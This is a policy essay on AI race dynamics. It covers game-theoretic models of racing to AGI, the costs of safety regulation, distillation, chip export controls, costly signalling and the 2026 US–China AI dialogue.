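*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) for the research organization RAND, assumes that it never would. In its model, two equal countries are developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks. Each country either continues at a steady pace or speeds up by neglecting safety. If either speeds up, both face the full added risk.

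Suppose arriving first is worth 100 and arriving second 40. At equal speeds, each country has a 50% chance of being first. Speeding up alone raises this to 70%, which is worth 12, but if either country speeds up, both bear a shared risk. If that risk lowers each country's payoff by less than 12, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by speeding up whatever the other does, but both would be better off at a steady pace. If the loss is 20, a country whose rival is steady prefers to stay steady. But a mutual race is also stable, because a country that slowed down while its rival kept racing would still lose the 20 and would be less likely to arrive first.

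In this model, one country's stricter rules make no difference to world risk unless its rival also slows down. This result depends on the strong assumption that a second careless program adds no risk, though two are probably more dangerous than one. Abraham and colleagues list this among the assumptions that future work could change.

In another version of the model, the countries choose repeatedly until AGI arrives. This makes it easier for both to keep a steady pace, because each can threaten to race permanently if the other breaks the arrangement. The threat works best if AGI is unlikely to arrive soon and steady development brings good returns in the meantime. Each country must also be able to notice a breach and speed up in response. A law restricting development would therefore remove the threat unless it allowed the government to relax the rules if a rival raced ahead.

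In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that the race is not a prisoner's dilemma. They say that supporters of racing overestimate the benefits of winning, and that racing makes a rival more likely to race. If they are right, a country that keeps a steady pace makes its rival less likely to race, a benefit that the payoffs above leave out.

### Racing for a prize not worth winning

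*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. With more firms in the race, each devotes more of its resources to speed. Beyond a critical number of firms, they all race even after concluding that achieving AGI would, on average, make the winner worse off.

Racing to build AGI is rational, even for a firm that expects to end up worse off, if someone else will build it anyway. Suppose a safe win is worth 100 to the winner, a catastrophe is worth −150 to every firm, and whoever builds AGI has an even chance of either result. Winning is worth −25 on average, but losing is worth −75, because the loser faces the same risk of catastrophe with no chance of the prize. Each firm therefore prefers to be the one that builds AGI, but would also welcome a rule that stopped everyone. The University of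 Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* suggests that these incentives explain why some AI executives ask for regulation while spending billions on the technology they warn about.

Restraint by a single competitor looks more promising in the Chicago study. If one firm can bind itself to a slower, safer approach, its rivals should slow down too, because they are under less pressure to hurry. A national law might serve as that commitment for a country's developers, provided foreign developers believe it will last.

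Gan's model of competing laboratories suggests that when one laboratory slows down, the others may not follow. If all the laboratories start at the same speed, a small slowdown by one makes the others slow down only if the winner's prize is more than N(N − 2) times what each surviving laboratory keeps, where N is the number of laboratories. Any prize is enough for two laboratories, but it must be more than three times as large for three laboratories and more than 15 times as large for five. Below that threshold, the others speed up. A slowdown is therefore more likely to spread between two rivals than among five.

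### A domestic rule that raises world risk

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) applies a similar model to two countries and finds that two kinds of domestic rule lower the probability of catastrophe from the leader's own program but raise the probability for the world when the laggard keeps racing. One caps the risk that development may create each month, and the other imposes a lag on the models used for research. Both slow the leader mainly near the end of the race, so the laggard can catch up just when AI is most powerful and dangerous. A rule that spreads the same delay more evenly could protect people at home without raising the global risk as much.

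In Gan's model, a leader that stops can also stay ahead for longer than its initial lead. The laggard starts six months behind and gets 81% of its initial progress by learning from the leader. When the leader stops, the laggard has less and less left to learn, so it needs 12 months to catch up. A laggard with as much computing power as the leader would need only 4.4 months. How long a leader can pause alone therefore depends heavily on whether its rival is copying or inventing.

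Matching rules in both countries would avoid the problem, but Gan finds that a voluntary agreement to pause can stop working as computing power grows. Each month, a country that cheated could catch up faster, leaving the other less time to respond and making adequate monitoring more expensive. In Gan's example, the agreement is workable for 18.9 months, or 31.8 if monitoring costs half as much. These figures depend on assumed costs and benefits, so comparing them is more useful than relying on their exact values.

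### What the results depend on

Most of these models have only two competitors. A third competitor can undo a pause by the other two, as often happens with open-weight releases. Gan's condition suggests that each additional competitor makes restraint less likely to spread.

Racing looks better in a model with a single prize than in one where AI brings many smaller gains that several countries can share. In Roussel and colleagues' example, if the winner's advantage falls from 1 to 0.7, both countries can pause once a catastrophe is about 2.2 times as bad as a safe win is good, instead of 3.56 times. Governments can influence the winner's advantage as well as their own rules, for example by promising a rival access to the technology's benefits.

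The least realistic assumption is that everyone knows the risk. If the leader believes that C is 4 and the laggard believes it is 1, the leader pauses and the laggard races, whatever the true value. In that case, getting both governments to accept the same evidence about the danger could do more good than a stricter law in the leading country. The section on signals considers whether a government can build the trust this requires by making sacrifices at home.

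| Model | Effect of one country's stricter rules on world risk | Assumptions that drive the result |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | A weak minimum for the leader raises it if it binds; a very strict one lowers it | Two teams know each other's capability; the higher score always takes the single prize |
| *Safety Not Guaranteed* | Safer technology can lower it or raise it | Two states know the risk and adjust their behavior to it |
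| Emery-Xu and colleagues | Disclosure by both lowers it unless the race is very decisive; disclosure by one is not covered | Two countries compete for a single prize and choose their safety level once |
| Roussel and colleagues | A pause by the leader lowers it, even if the laggard races | Racing carries the same known 15% risk for both countries |
| Abraham and colleagues | No change unless the rival slows down too | One country's haste is enough to cause the full shared cost |
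| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | A binding commitment lowers it if countries behave like the firms in the model | Rivals under less pressure put more of their resources into safety |
| Gan, two-country model | Rules that slow the leader late in the race can raise it | One laggard keeps racing, and the danger is greatest near the end |

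## Does regulation cost a country its lead over its rival?

Models of technology races usually assume that safety costs speed. Opponents of AI regulation in the United States make the same assumption and conclude that strict rules would hand the lead to China. Vice President JD Vance told the Paris AI summit in February 2025 that excessive regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off", a remark that *Mutually Assured Deregulation* treats as typical of the debate. As a claim about risk to the world, the argument has four premises:

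- Safety rules slow AI development in the country that adopts them.
- They slow the country's rival less.
- The slowdown is large compared with the country's lead.
- A lead for the rival would be more dangerous than the country's own lead without the rules.

The argument needs all four. Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes about AI governance, breaks them into smaller questions in *Cruxes on US lead for some domestic AI regulation*, using "China" for whichever foreign country would benefit. Many rules don't raise the problem. A duty to report incidents or clearer liability law hardly slows anyone, and limits on publishing research or model weights would slow foreign developers more than American ones. The worry applies mainly to rules such as strict limits on large training runs.

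### What safety duties cost a developer

The nonprofit behind The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated the cost of the strictest rules for general-purpose models then under negotiation in the EU. For a model trained with 10²⁶ operations, it counted three new expenses:

- €644,000 for five extra staff to test the model for a little over five months
- €410,000 for outside evaluators, including a second round in case the model fails the first
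- €360,000 for documentation and a system of quality management

The duties would cost a total of €1.4 million, or 0.07% of the roughly €2 billion that the developer would invest in chips, other hardware, energy and a year's salaries. For a model trained with a hundredth of the computing power, the share is 1.34%. The Future Society wanted strict rules and had to assume most of these figures. But for the largest models, the true cost would have to be about 14 times the estimate to reach 1% of the investment.

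Reporting duties cost even less. The Biden administration proposed that developers of advanced models report to the Commerce Department every quarter. The department expected this to take 5,000 hours a year across at most 15 companies, or 333 hours each, which is about two months of one person's work. Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, argues that official estimates like this are often too low. Industry groups agreed, and the head of a crypto payments company put the cost at up to $815,500 a year for each company. When Rinehart had three chatbots play a compliance officer, they estimated 280 to 1,140 hours for the first year. Even the highest of these figures is trivial for a company that spends billions on a model. The tens of billions of dollars in Rinehart's article come from California privacy rules that could apply to 52,000 businesses of all kinds.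 Those rules may cost too much, but they don't slow the training of frontier models.

A small cost can still come with a long delay, however. The Future Society estimates that the internal tests cost 0.03% of the investment but take more than five months. If the developer had to finish them before releasing the model, the delay would be longer than the roughly three months by which the best Chinese open-weight model trails closed models. A developer in a hurry would hire 25 testers instead of five and finish in about a month at a similar cost, or start testing during training.

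Delaying releases also shrinks a lead less than slowing research does. Suppose the leader is six months ahead. If a review holds up each release by a month, its lead in released models falls to five months and stays there, because work on the next model continues during the review. If a rule instead slows the leader's research by 10%, the lead shrinks by 1.2 months every year and is gone after five years. The testing and reporting duties now in force in the EU and the American states can delay releases but barely slow research, while a cap on training runs would slow research directly.

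Developers had also adopted many safety practices before any law required them. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice* compares the measures in a draft of the EU's code with the public documents of more than a dozen companies and lists what they already do. As Stein-Perlman points out, a rule that companies already follow doesn't slow them down, but it adds little safety. So supporters of a law can't claim both that it only codifies current practice and that it will greatly reduce risk at the leading companies.

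Gilad Abiri's *Mutually Assured Deregulation* goes further and argues that good rules often speed innovation up. Abiri credits environmental standards with creating the electric carmakers Tesla and BYD, and cites a review that found environmental rules generally have small effects on competitiveness. But small effects don't show that rules help, and the fall in European venture deals after the GDPR suggests that they can hurt. The evidence suggests that current frontier safety duties cost very little money and take at most a few weeks, if developers plan for them.

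### Chinese rules and borrowed progress

China also makes its developers wait for a review before release. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, report that companies had registered more than 700 generative AI models with the Chinese internet regulator by the end of 2025, each after a security assessment. They conclude that review before release can coexist with a fast-moving industry. Their comparison of the United States, the EU and China marks every Chinese policy it covers as "enforced" and most American ones as "phasing in". But it records only whether rules are in force, not how much they delay developers or how much harm they prevent. The Chinese review deals largely with political content, so it takes up developers' time while doing little about pathogens or cyberattacks. Its existence still refutes the claim that Chinese developers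 face no rules.

Beijing has also accepted slower progress for the sake of other goals. In January 2026 the US government stopped presuming that it would refuse sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China and began to consider them case by case, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. Chinese officials then discouraged developers in China from buying the H200, although it was better than the domestic chips available, because they wanted the orders to go to Chinese chipmakers. Graylin and Rosenwasser infer that China is not in an all-out sprint to AGI. But Beijing may equally expect a long race and want its own supply of chips for it.

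American progress also speeds up Chinese progress, partly through distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a more capable one. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation published by AsiaOne, reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents. In one typical project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with another OpenAI model, and made 10,750 bilingual examples to train an Alibaba model. Distillation helps developers who are short of chips because they can reuse each expensive American answer many times.

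In September 2026, three American security agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of distilling American models on an industrial scale. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, the agencies called distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of how these companies build models. They described fraudulent accounts and middlemen who hide where requests come from, and alleged that Z.ai had taken billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus. They also said DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure for its training cost leaves out the cost of the distilled data. They were more cautious about the Chinese government's role, writing that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness".

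China's commerce ministry rejected the accusations the next day. According to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), the ministry said that distillation is a neutral technique used around the world, that American companies distill Chinese models too, and that China would answer any sanctions with countermeasures. The claim about American companies is correct. Sequoia Capital's *America’s Open-Model Paradox* describes how Thinking Machines, an American developer, used data from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in the early fine-tuning of its model Inkling. But Moonshot publishes Kimi's weights for others to use, while OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' output to train competitors.

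The two sides also disagree about how much distillation has helped narrow the gap. An American official told Reuters that Washington sees it as the main reason, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms and data. *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (2026), written by a developer who also uses the technique, supports the second view, arguing that distilled data mostly gives a model a starting point and that the big gains come later, from reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a computer can check. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* adds that copying a leader's methods or training on its output mainly helps a company catch up, and that the company has to develop better methods of its own to overtake the leader.

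A follower that depends on the leader slows down when the leader does, which weakens the lost-lead argument. If half of Chinese progress came from following American models, a rule that slowed American research by 10% would slow Chinese research by 5%. The lead would shrink by 0.6 months a year instead of 1.2. Nobody has measured the share, but it is clearly above zero.

Some safety rules could lengthen the lead. Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November 2026 and missed the date, partly because American companies had become better at blocking distillation, according to a source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). A law that made every American developer guard its models this well would reduce theft and misuse and also slow Chinese developers.

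### Chip policy and safety rules compared

Percentages are the most common but least useful measure of the American lead. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports figures from Bloomberg Intelligence, whose measure of the gap had averaged 10% to 15% over the previous year. By October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3%. Abiri, using data that end in early 2025, reports a fall from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. A gap that was already 2% in early 2025 can't have reached a record low of 6% in June 2026, so these figures must come from different scales. A percentage of a test score also doesn't show how long China would need to catch up, so the lag of about three months is a more useful measure.

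With a lead that short, a delay of a few weeks matters. But chip policy can change the lead by much more than current safety rules do. Since November 19, 2026, the United States has required licenses for advanced American chips in overseas data centers that supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. The Business Times reports that Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months and expects that interval to grow to 12 months or more if it loses access to such data centers entirely. Z.ai's delayed flagship could slip into 2027. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) estimates that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind.

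Suppose every major release is an equal step forward. If the chip rule cut Moonshot from two releases a year to one, the company would fall another six months behind each year. A 30-day review of American models before release, the longest that President Trump's June order asks for, would shorten the visible lead by one month, but only once. So in the first year, the chip rule would add six times as much to the lead as the review took away.

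The real difference is probably smaller. A company that works on a model for a year will probably make a bigger step than it would in six months. Moonshot's forecast comes from unnamed sources and assumes a complete cutoff, whereas the new rule requires licenses. Many restricted chips have also reached China despite American controls. Ferreira (2026), in *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3*, reports the US government's allegation that Moonshot bought restricted Nvidia systems as well as renting foreign ones. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. If these were all H100s, which draw about 1.4 kilowatts each with servers and cooling, there would be roughly a million of them, more than 30 times the number needed to train a model with 10²⁶ operations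 in three months.

The US government created some of the leaks itself. In May 2025 it announced it would not enforce a Biden-era rule on worldwide access to AI chips. According to Quartz (2026), this may have let Chinese companies get Nvidia's best processors through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. A government that approves or tolerates such sales can hardly argue that it can't give up any of its lead for a month of safety testing.

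Graylin and Rosenwasser think chip controls have failed to achieve their goal, because the gap narrowed during three years of tightening and Chinese developers learned to work more efficiently. The baseline problem applies here too, since the gap might have closed faster without controls, and Moonshot's forecast suggests that chips still matter a lot. The experts in Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China's AI Labs* (2026) expect the new curbs to hurt China's labs in the short term but to give Beijing more reason to develop its own chips. Controls may therefore preserve a lead for only a few years. A government could use those years to adopt stricter safety rules without losing its lead, but if it uses them only to develop faster, the controls do nothing to make its own models safer.

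### Is a rival's lead more dangerous?

A safety rule changes only the odds of which country leads, and it also makes the regulating country's lead safer. People often defend the last premise by asking whether we would rather see the United States or China in front, but that question leaves out both effects.

Suppose that without a rule the leading country has an 80% chance of staying ahead, and that its lead would cause the world 10 units of expected harm while the rival's would cause 14. The total expected harm is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 14, or 10.8. If a rule lowers the harm from the country's own lead to 7, the world is better off as long as the rival's chance of taking the lead stays below 54%, more than double the original 20%. If the rival's lead would cause 100 units of harm, however, the limit falls to 23%, and even a small slowdown could make the rule do more harm than good. The risk of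 losing the lead is therefore a strong argument against the rule only if the rival would be far more dangerous or the rule would achieve very little.

People who fear a Chinese lead mainly worry that Chinese developers take fewer precautions and that Chinese control of powerful AI would be worse in itself. Stein-Perlman's impression is that leading American companies are much safer, and that the second concern is also valid but matters less. The complete failure of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 to refuse harmful requests fits the first concern, but Moonshot's decision to limit its model's hacking ability does not. Chinese developers should also be compared with unregulated American ones. American developers already face rules in California and the EU, so their record may overstate how careful they would be without them.

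The other reason is political. Anthropic argues in an essay on AI leadership in 2028 that democracies must stay ahead because leading countries can shape the rules and norms for AI. The company wants the United States to protect its advantage in computing power, and would itself profit from measures that hold back Chinese competitors. The argument still has some force, since an authoritarian government could use powerful AI to entrench itself and coerce its neighbors. But it supports a lead for a country that has rules to offer, and a government that stays ahead by refusing to regulate has few for others to adopt.

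Abiri argues that an unregulated lead protects nobody, including the leader, in the near, medium or long term. The near-term dangers are cyberattacks and mass disinformation, and a country that drops its disclosure and liability rules makes both easier for its adversaries. In the medium term, AI could guide small groups through making a biological weapon, and deregulation would remove safeguards such as tests of dangerous models and screening of orders for synthetic DNA. In the long term, governments and companies that race toward AGI would deploy systems they can't control.

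Abiri's case is strongest for misuse, because a terrorist can use any available model, whichever country is ahead. It is weaker where it relies on leads lasting only months. If leads fade that quickly, neither regulation nor deregulation changes a country's position much, and the dispute matters less than either side thinks. But if AI systems take over most AI research, a lead of a few months could grow instead of fading, and test scores from 2024 and early 2025 can't rule that out.

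Stein-Perlman raises the question of timing, which both sides tend to neglect. A country that uses up its lead on caution now may have none left when AI is more dangerous and caution is more valuable. That is a good reason to avoid limits that slow work on today's models if the same limits would do more good later, but not to avoid testing that causes little delay and gives regulators practice before they need it. A government might also repeal a rule that slowed development once it saw its lead disappearing, and it would then have lost the time without keeping the protection. Stein-Perlman tentatively concludes that the United States should adopt safety measures that don't affect speed, slow foreign developers where it can, and avoid slowing its own leading companies much. Evidence that foreign developers are further behind, or that American ones are less careful than they seem, would change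 that view.

### Does deregulation spread?

A country that loosens its rules may lead others to do the same. In the accounting identity, loosening by countries that follow its example counts toward S, and loosening by a rival in response counts toward R. If the effect is real, a government that deregulates to stay ahead makes the world more dangerous both directly and by leading others to deregulate, which also erases part of the speed advantage it gained.

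Abiri describes American pressure on allies to loosen their rules and notes that the EU's action plan of April 2025 emphasizes competitiveness. The EU has since postponed its high-risk rules and withdrawn a proposed directive on AI liability. The European Commission announced on February 11, 2025, the same day that Vance spoke in Paris, that it would drop the directive, but it must have drafted the announcement before the speech. Earlier American pressure or complaints from European companies may have influenced the decision, but we can't tell which from the date.

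Graylin and Rosenwasser make a similar mistake about timing. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 a day after the US government restricted Anthropic's newest models in June 2026, and a Brazilian city and a Japanese company announced models soon afterwards. They call all three announcements responses to American policy. But training a large model takes months, so the restriction can have affected only the release date and the advertising.

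There is better evidence of rivals trading concessions on export controls than on AI safety rules. In November 2025 the United States suspended for a year a rule that extended its export controls to affiliates of restricted companies, and China suspended new controls on rare earths, the metals used in magnets and electronics. Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One-Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* (2025) describes the suspensions as parts of one deal that followed a meeting between the two presidents. Each government loosened its rules because the other did. An official fact sheet recorded the bargain, but no comparable document exists for AI safety rules.

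Which rules a government loosens can suggest whose pressure it was responding to. The EU delayed its rules for high-risk AI systems, which affect many European companies, but kept its duties for general-purpose models, which fall mostly on American developers. If it had been giving in to Washington, it would more likely have done the reverse. Pressure from European businesses is a better explanation, although those businesses may have been worried about American competitors.

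After President Trump revoked Biden's AI order in January 2025, China brought its labelling rules into force and later proposed export controls on AI hacking tools. If competition with the United States drives deregulation, China should have been the first to loosen its rules. Competition had a limited effect even inside the United States. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to stop states from regulating AI for ten years, and supporters warned that the country would otherwise lose to China. The measure never became law, and California, New York and Illinois went on to pass their own AI laws. American deregulation may have made some of these rules weaker than they would have been, but nobody has yet shown that it did.

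American policy in 2027 could provide a better test of whether fear of American competition caused the European delays. The White House accord is due to produce minimum standards for internal controls in January, and New York's law takes effect the same month. If that fear was the cause, calls for further delay should weaken as American developers take on similar duties. If the calls continue unchanged, the causes more likely lie in Europe.

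## Domestic rules as signals to a rival

A government can't see its rival's plans for AI, so it infers them from the rival's actions, including how the rival regulates its own developers. If Washington makes American companies hold back a dangerous model, officials in Beijing may conclude that the United States takes the danger seriously and would keep an agreement about it. Or they may suspect a trick. If either conclusion changes Chinese policy, the change belongs to R in the accounting identity.

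### Costly signals

A costly signal is an act that reveals an actor's intentions because an actor with other intentions would lose too much by doing it. Suppose a government is either careful, and would accept slower AI development in return for less risk, or racing, and would not. Its rival can't tell which. Either kind would gain 6 units if the rival believed it was careful and slowed down in response. Both kinds will give speeches about safety, because they lose almost nothing by doing so, and the rival learns nothing. A careful government loses 2 units by passing a strict testing law, because it wanted most of the tests anyway, but a racing government loses 10. Only a careful government gains more than it loses from the law, so the rival can trust that a government that passes it is careful.

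Real governments are less predictable, so a signal changes the rival's estimate without making it certain. Suppose the rival initially thinks there is a 40% chance that the government is careful. If careful governments give safety speeches 95% of the time and racing ones 90%, a speech raises that estimate only to 41%. If careful governments pass a strict law half the time and racing ones 5% of the time, passing a law raises it to 87% and failing to pass one lowers it to 26%.

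The law loses most of this effect if the rival can't tell whether anyone enforces it. If, in another 40% of cases, racing governments pass laws they don't intend to enforce, and the rival sees only the text, a law raises the figure from 40% to just 43%.

Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguishes two ways for a leader to send a costly signal. A leader who sinks costs pays at once, for example by mobilizing troops, whatever happens later. A leader who ties their hands suffers only if they back down, because people at home punish broken commitments. A government sinks costs when it pays for an AI testing institute, and ties its hands when it passes a law that it would have to repeal in public. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, credits Fearon with separating signaling from commitment, which scholars had often confused. That distinction matters for AI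 because a law can commit a government to caution even if the government never wanted to be careful.

In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands, even though this creates a greater risk of war. The model is about threats to fight. When a government instead binds itself to go slowly, the danger is that it may be unable to speed up if its rival cheats.

Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* adds two more types of cost. Installment costs fall due over time whatever the government does, like the salaries of permanent inspectors. A government pays reducible costs at the start but recovers some of them if it keeps its word, as with a testing center that is useful only while testing continues. In Quek's experiments, all four types could make a signal more credible when the costs were high, and reducible costs could do so even when they were low.

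### What a rival can learn from each measure

| Measure | Cost to a government that intends to race | What a rival can check |
|---|---|---|
| Speech | Almost none | Only the words |
| Voluntary pledge | Embarrassment if companies break it | Whatever the companies choose to publish |
| Binding law | Slower development if enforced, and a public vote to repeal it | The text, and any fines or orders that officials announce |
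| Published safety tests | Time, and public knowledge of its models' weaknesses | The results, if the rival can use the same model |
| Outside inspection | Little chance of cheating at the inspected sites | Conditions at those sites |

Any ranking of these signals is rough, since a detailed test report can reveal more than a vague law. The White House accord is a fairly weak signal because auditors report to the companies' own boards, and Chinese officials can't check the findings. California's SB 53 is harder to abandon, but it shows what state legislators want, and Beijing cares mainly about the president and the Pentagon. SB 53 also excludes lawful federal activity, and the EU's AI Act excludes military systems, so a rival that fears an AI-assisted attack learns almost nothing from either law.

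A rival can check a published test result by repeating the test. The British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 themselves, so they didn't have to rely on Moonshot's claims about its hacking ability. But no foreign government can repeat a test on a model that a company has not released, and the most dangerous models usually go unreleased for some time.

No country lets a rival inspect its AI laboratories. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles let American and Soviet inspectors watch the gates of each other's missile plants and measure what came out. But an inspector at a data center would see the same chips whether they were being used to run a model for customers or to train the next one.

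Measures that reveal a lot about intentions also tend to reveal abilities and weaknesses. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) quotes Jeannette Chu, a former American export-control official in Beijing, who supports talks because they show Washington where Chinese AI is going. Chu asked whether the United States wanted to lose its ability to understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it". Such remarks give Chinese negotiators a good reason to reveal less.

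### Restraint, weakness or a way to lock in a lead

An American official could describe the June 2026 order against foreign use of Anthropic's newest models as restraint, because it kept powerful hacking tools from spreading, while a Chinese official could see it as a way to keep those tools for Americans. Before the order, Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society had already written in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* that Beijing worried American companies would build strong hacking systems, deny China access to them, and leave Chinese telecom networks and infrastructure exposed.

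A rival will find it harder to see a rule as an attempt to hold it back if the rule binds the country's own developers at least as tightly as foreign ones. It may still suspect this, because if both countries slow down equally, the leader stays ahead for as long as the slowdown lasts. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay that called for a safety slowdown and also warned of "grave danger" from a Chinese lead. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that Beijing says it takes safety seriously but objects to measures that could stop it catching up. When the country that is behind proposes a pause, the leader worries that its rival only wants time to catch up.

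A rival may also see caution as weakness. According to Asia Times, Chinese state media and commentators said Washington asked for AI talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand. They cited the AI partnerships China formed with 28 countries in July. State media write for a domestic audience, so this may not be what Chinese leaders believe. If they do believe it, American restraint could encourage them to go faster, and R would be positive.

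### Sharing nuclear safety technology

The United States has faced a similar problem with nuclear weapons. In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding studied when the United States shared safety technology with other nuclear powers and when it refused. Much of the study concerns permissive action links (PALs), locks that prevent anyone without the right code from arming a nuclear weapon.

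President John F. Kennedy ordered locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe in 1962. His officials soon described the idea in public, partly in the hope that the Soviet Union would copy it, since an unauthorized Soviet launch would kill Americans. They kept the engineering secret. Early locks were so simple that the idea alone was useful. Later locks were built into the warhead, so engineers could hardly explain them without revealing how the warhead worked. Ding argues that sharing such complex technology takes not only political will but also trust that experts from the two countries have built by working together.

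In the 1990s the Clinton administration decided not to share permissive action links (PALs), the locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons, with China. After 2001 the Bush administration gave Pakistan equipment and training to guard its weapons, but not PALs. The *New York Times* reported in 2007 that in both cases officials feared revealing too much about American weapons. Pakistan, in turn, worried that American technology might contain a hidden switch that would let Washington disable Pakistan's arsenal. An AI developer might be just as wary of installing a rival's monitoring software.

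Contact between experts is easy to lose. Hecker (2026) recalls in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* that American and Chinese scientists began to cooperate on nuclear science, power and civil safety after the political opening of the early 1970s. Exchanges between the two countries' weapons laboratories ended in the late 1990s, amid American accusations that China had stolen warhead designs. The two governments opened a nuclear security center near Beijing in 2016, but NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear security, says strategic competition has since derailed official work. Experts outside government still met at the center in July 2026.

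RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) applies the lesson to AI. The United States may again benefit from making a competitor safer, but it has to avoid making Chinese AI more capable in the process. That is difficult because a technique that makes a model follow its developer's intentions more reliably also makes it a better product. RAND therefore suggests sharing risk management procedures or incident reports instead of technical methods.

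The Soviet case is better evidence that rivals can share safety ideas than that one country's precautions cause another to adopt similar ones. The Soviet Union developed its own locks, but its leaders had always wanted tight control over officers with nuclear weapons and might have installed the locks without the American example.

### The US–China talks of 2026

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Two years later, Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing and agreed to hold a new round, which the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). The governments announced few details before September.

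On September 20, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes AI discussions alongside the trade talks. Bessent said afterward that the two countries had established an AI dialogue and that the United States had proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security.

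Xi visited Washington later that week. On September 26, according to Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), both governments published statements announcing the dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. They also agreed to speed up work on crisis communications between their militaries. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two texts on AI, which match almost word for word. The American text sets the next exchange for "by November 2026" and the Chinese text for "in November 2026". The White House also said the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese text calls it AI. These differences are small, and because both texts are public, anyone can see that the governments agreed on the rest.

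The United States and China left the channel's most important details open. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it was unclear which incidents would count and what each side would have to tell the other. Earlier direct lines have a poor record. For example, when American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake in 1999, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts.

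Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that the channel doesn't require the two sides to trust each other first, only to accept that they share some vulnerabilities. Using it could then build trust, because a government that reports a failure by its own developer accepts embarrassment that a more secretive government would avoid. Setting up the channel reveals much less about a government because it is easy to do.

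Domestic rules could make the channel more useful. Companies usually notice an AI incident first, and a government can't warn its rival about an incident it hasn't heard of. Lim and Kok cite the lack of private-sector involvement as a gap in the plan. California's law gives developers 15 days to report a serious incident, and New York's will give them 72 hours once it takes effect in January 2027, but under both laws the reports go to state officials. A cyberattack by an AI system could be over long before either deadline. A federal duty to report such attacks within hours would give Washington warnings to pass on, which Beijing could compare with what it saw on its own networks.

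Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how this would work.

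One of Bessent's descriptions covers any military decision, while another covers only the launch of a major operation. "Involved" could also mean very little, since an officer who approves a list of 1,000 targets in an hour has 3.6 seconds for each. A rival could hardly check compliance, because a drone looks the same from outside whether or not its software waits for a person's approval.

In November 2024, President Joe Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their official accounts of the meeting. The later Shenzhen understanding covers much more, but the public evidence for it comes mainly from an interview with one American official.

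The evidence for a broader agreement on AI safety is weaker still. *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), from the financial news aggregator BigGo Finance, reports that the leaders agreed on minimum guardrails for managing AI safety. No official text or major news agency is known to have confirmed this, so it should not count as an agreement for now.

The dialogue's progress is also hard to judge. On November 11, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, reported that Bessent said the dialogue had been launched, much as he had said in September. Neither government is known to have published an account of the exchange due in November.

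### Mixed signals

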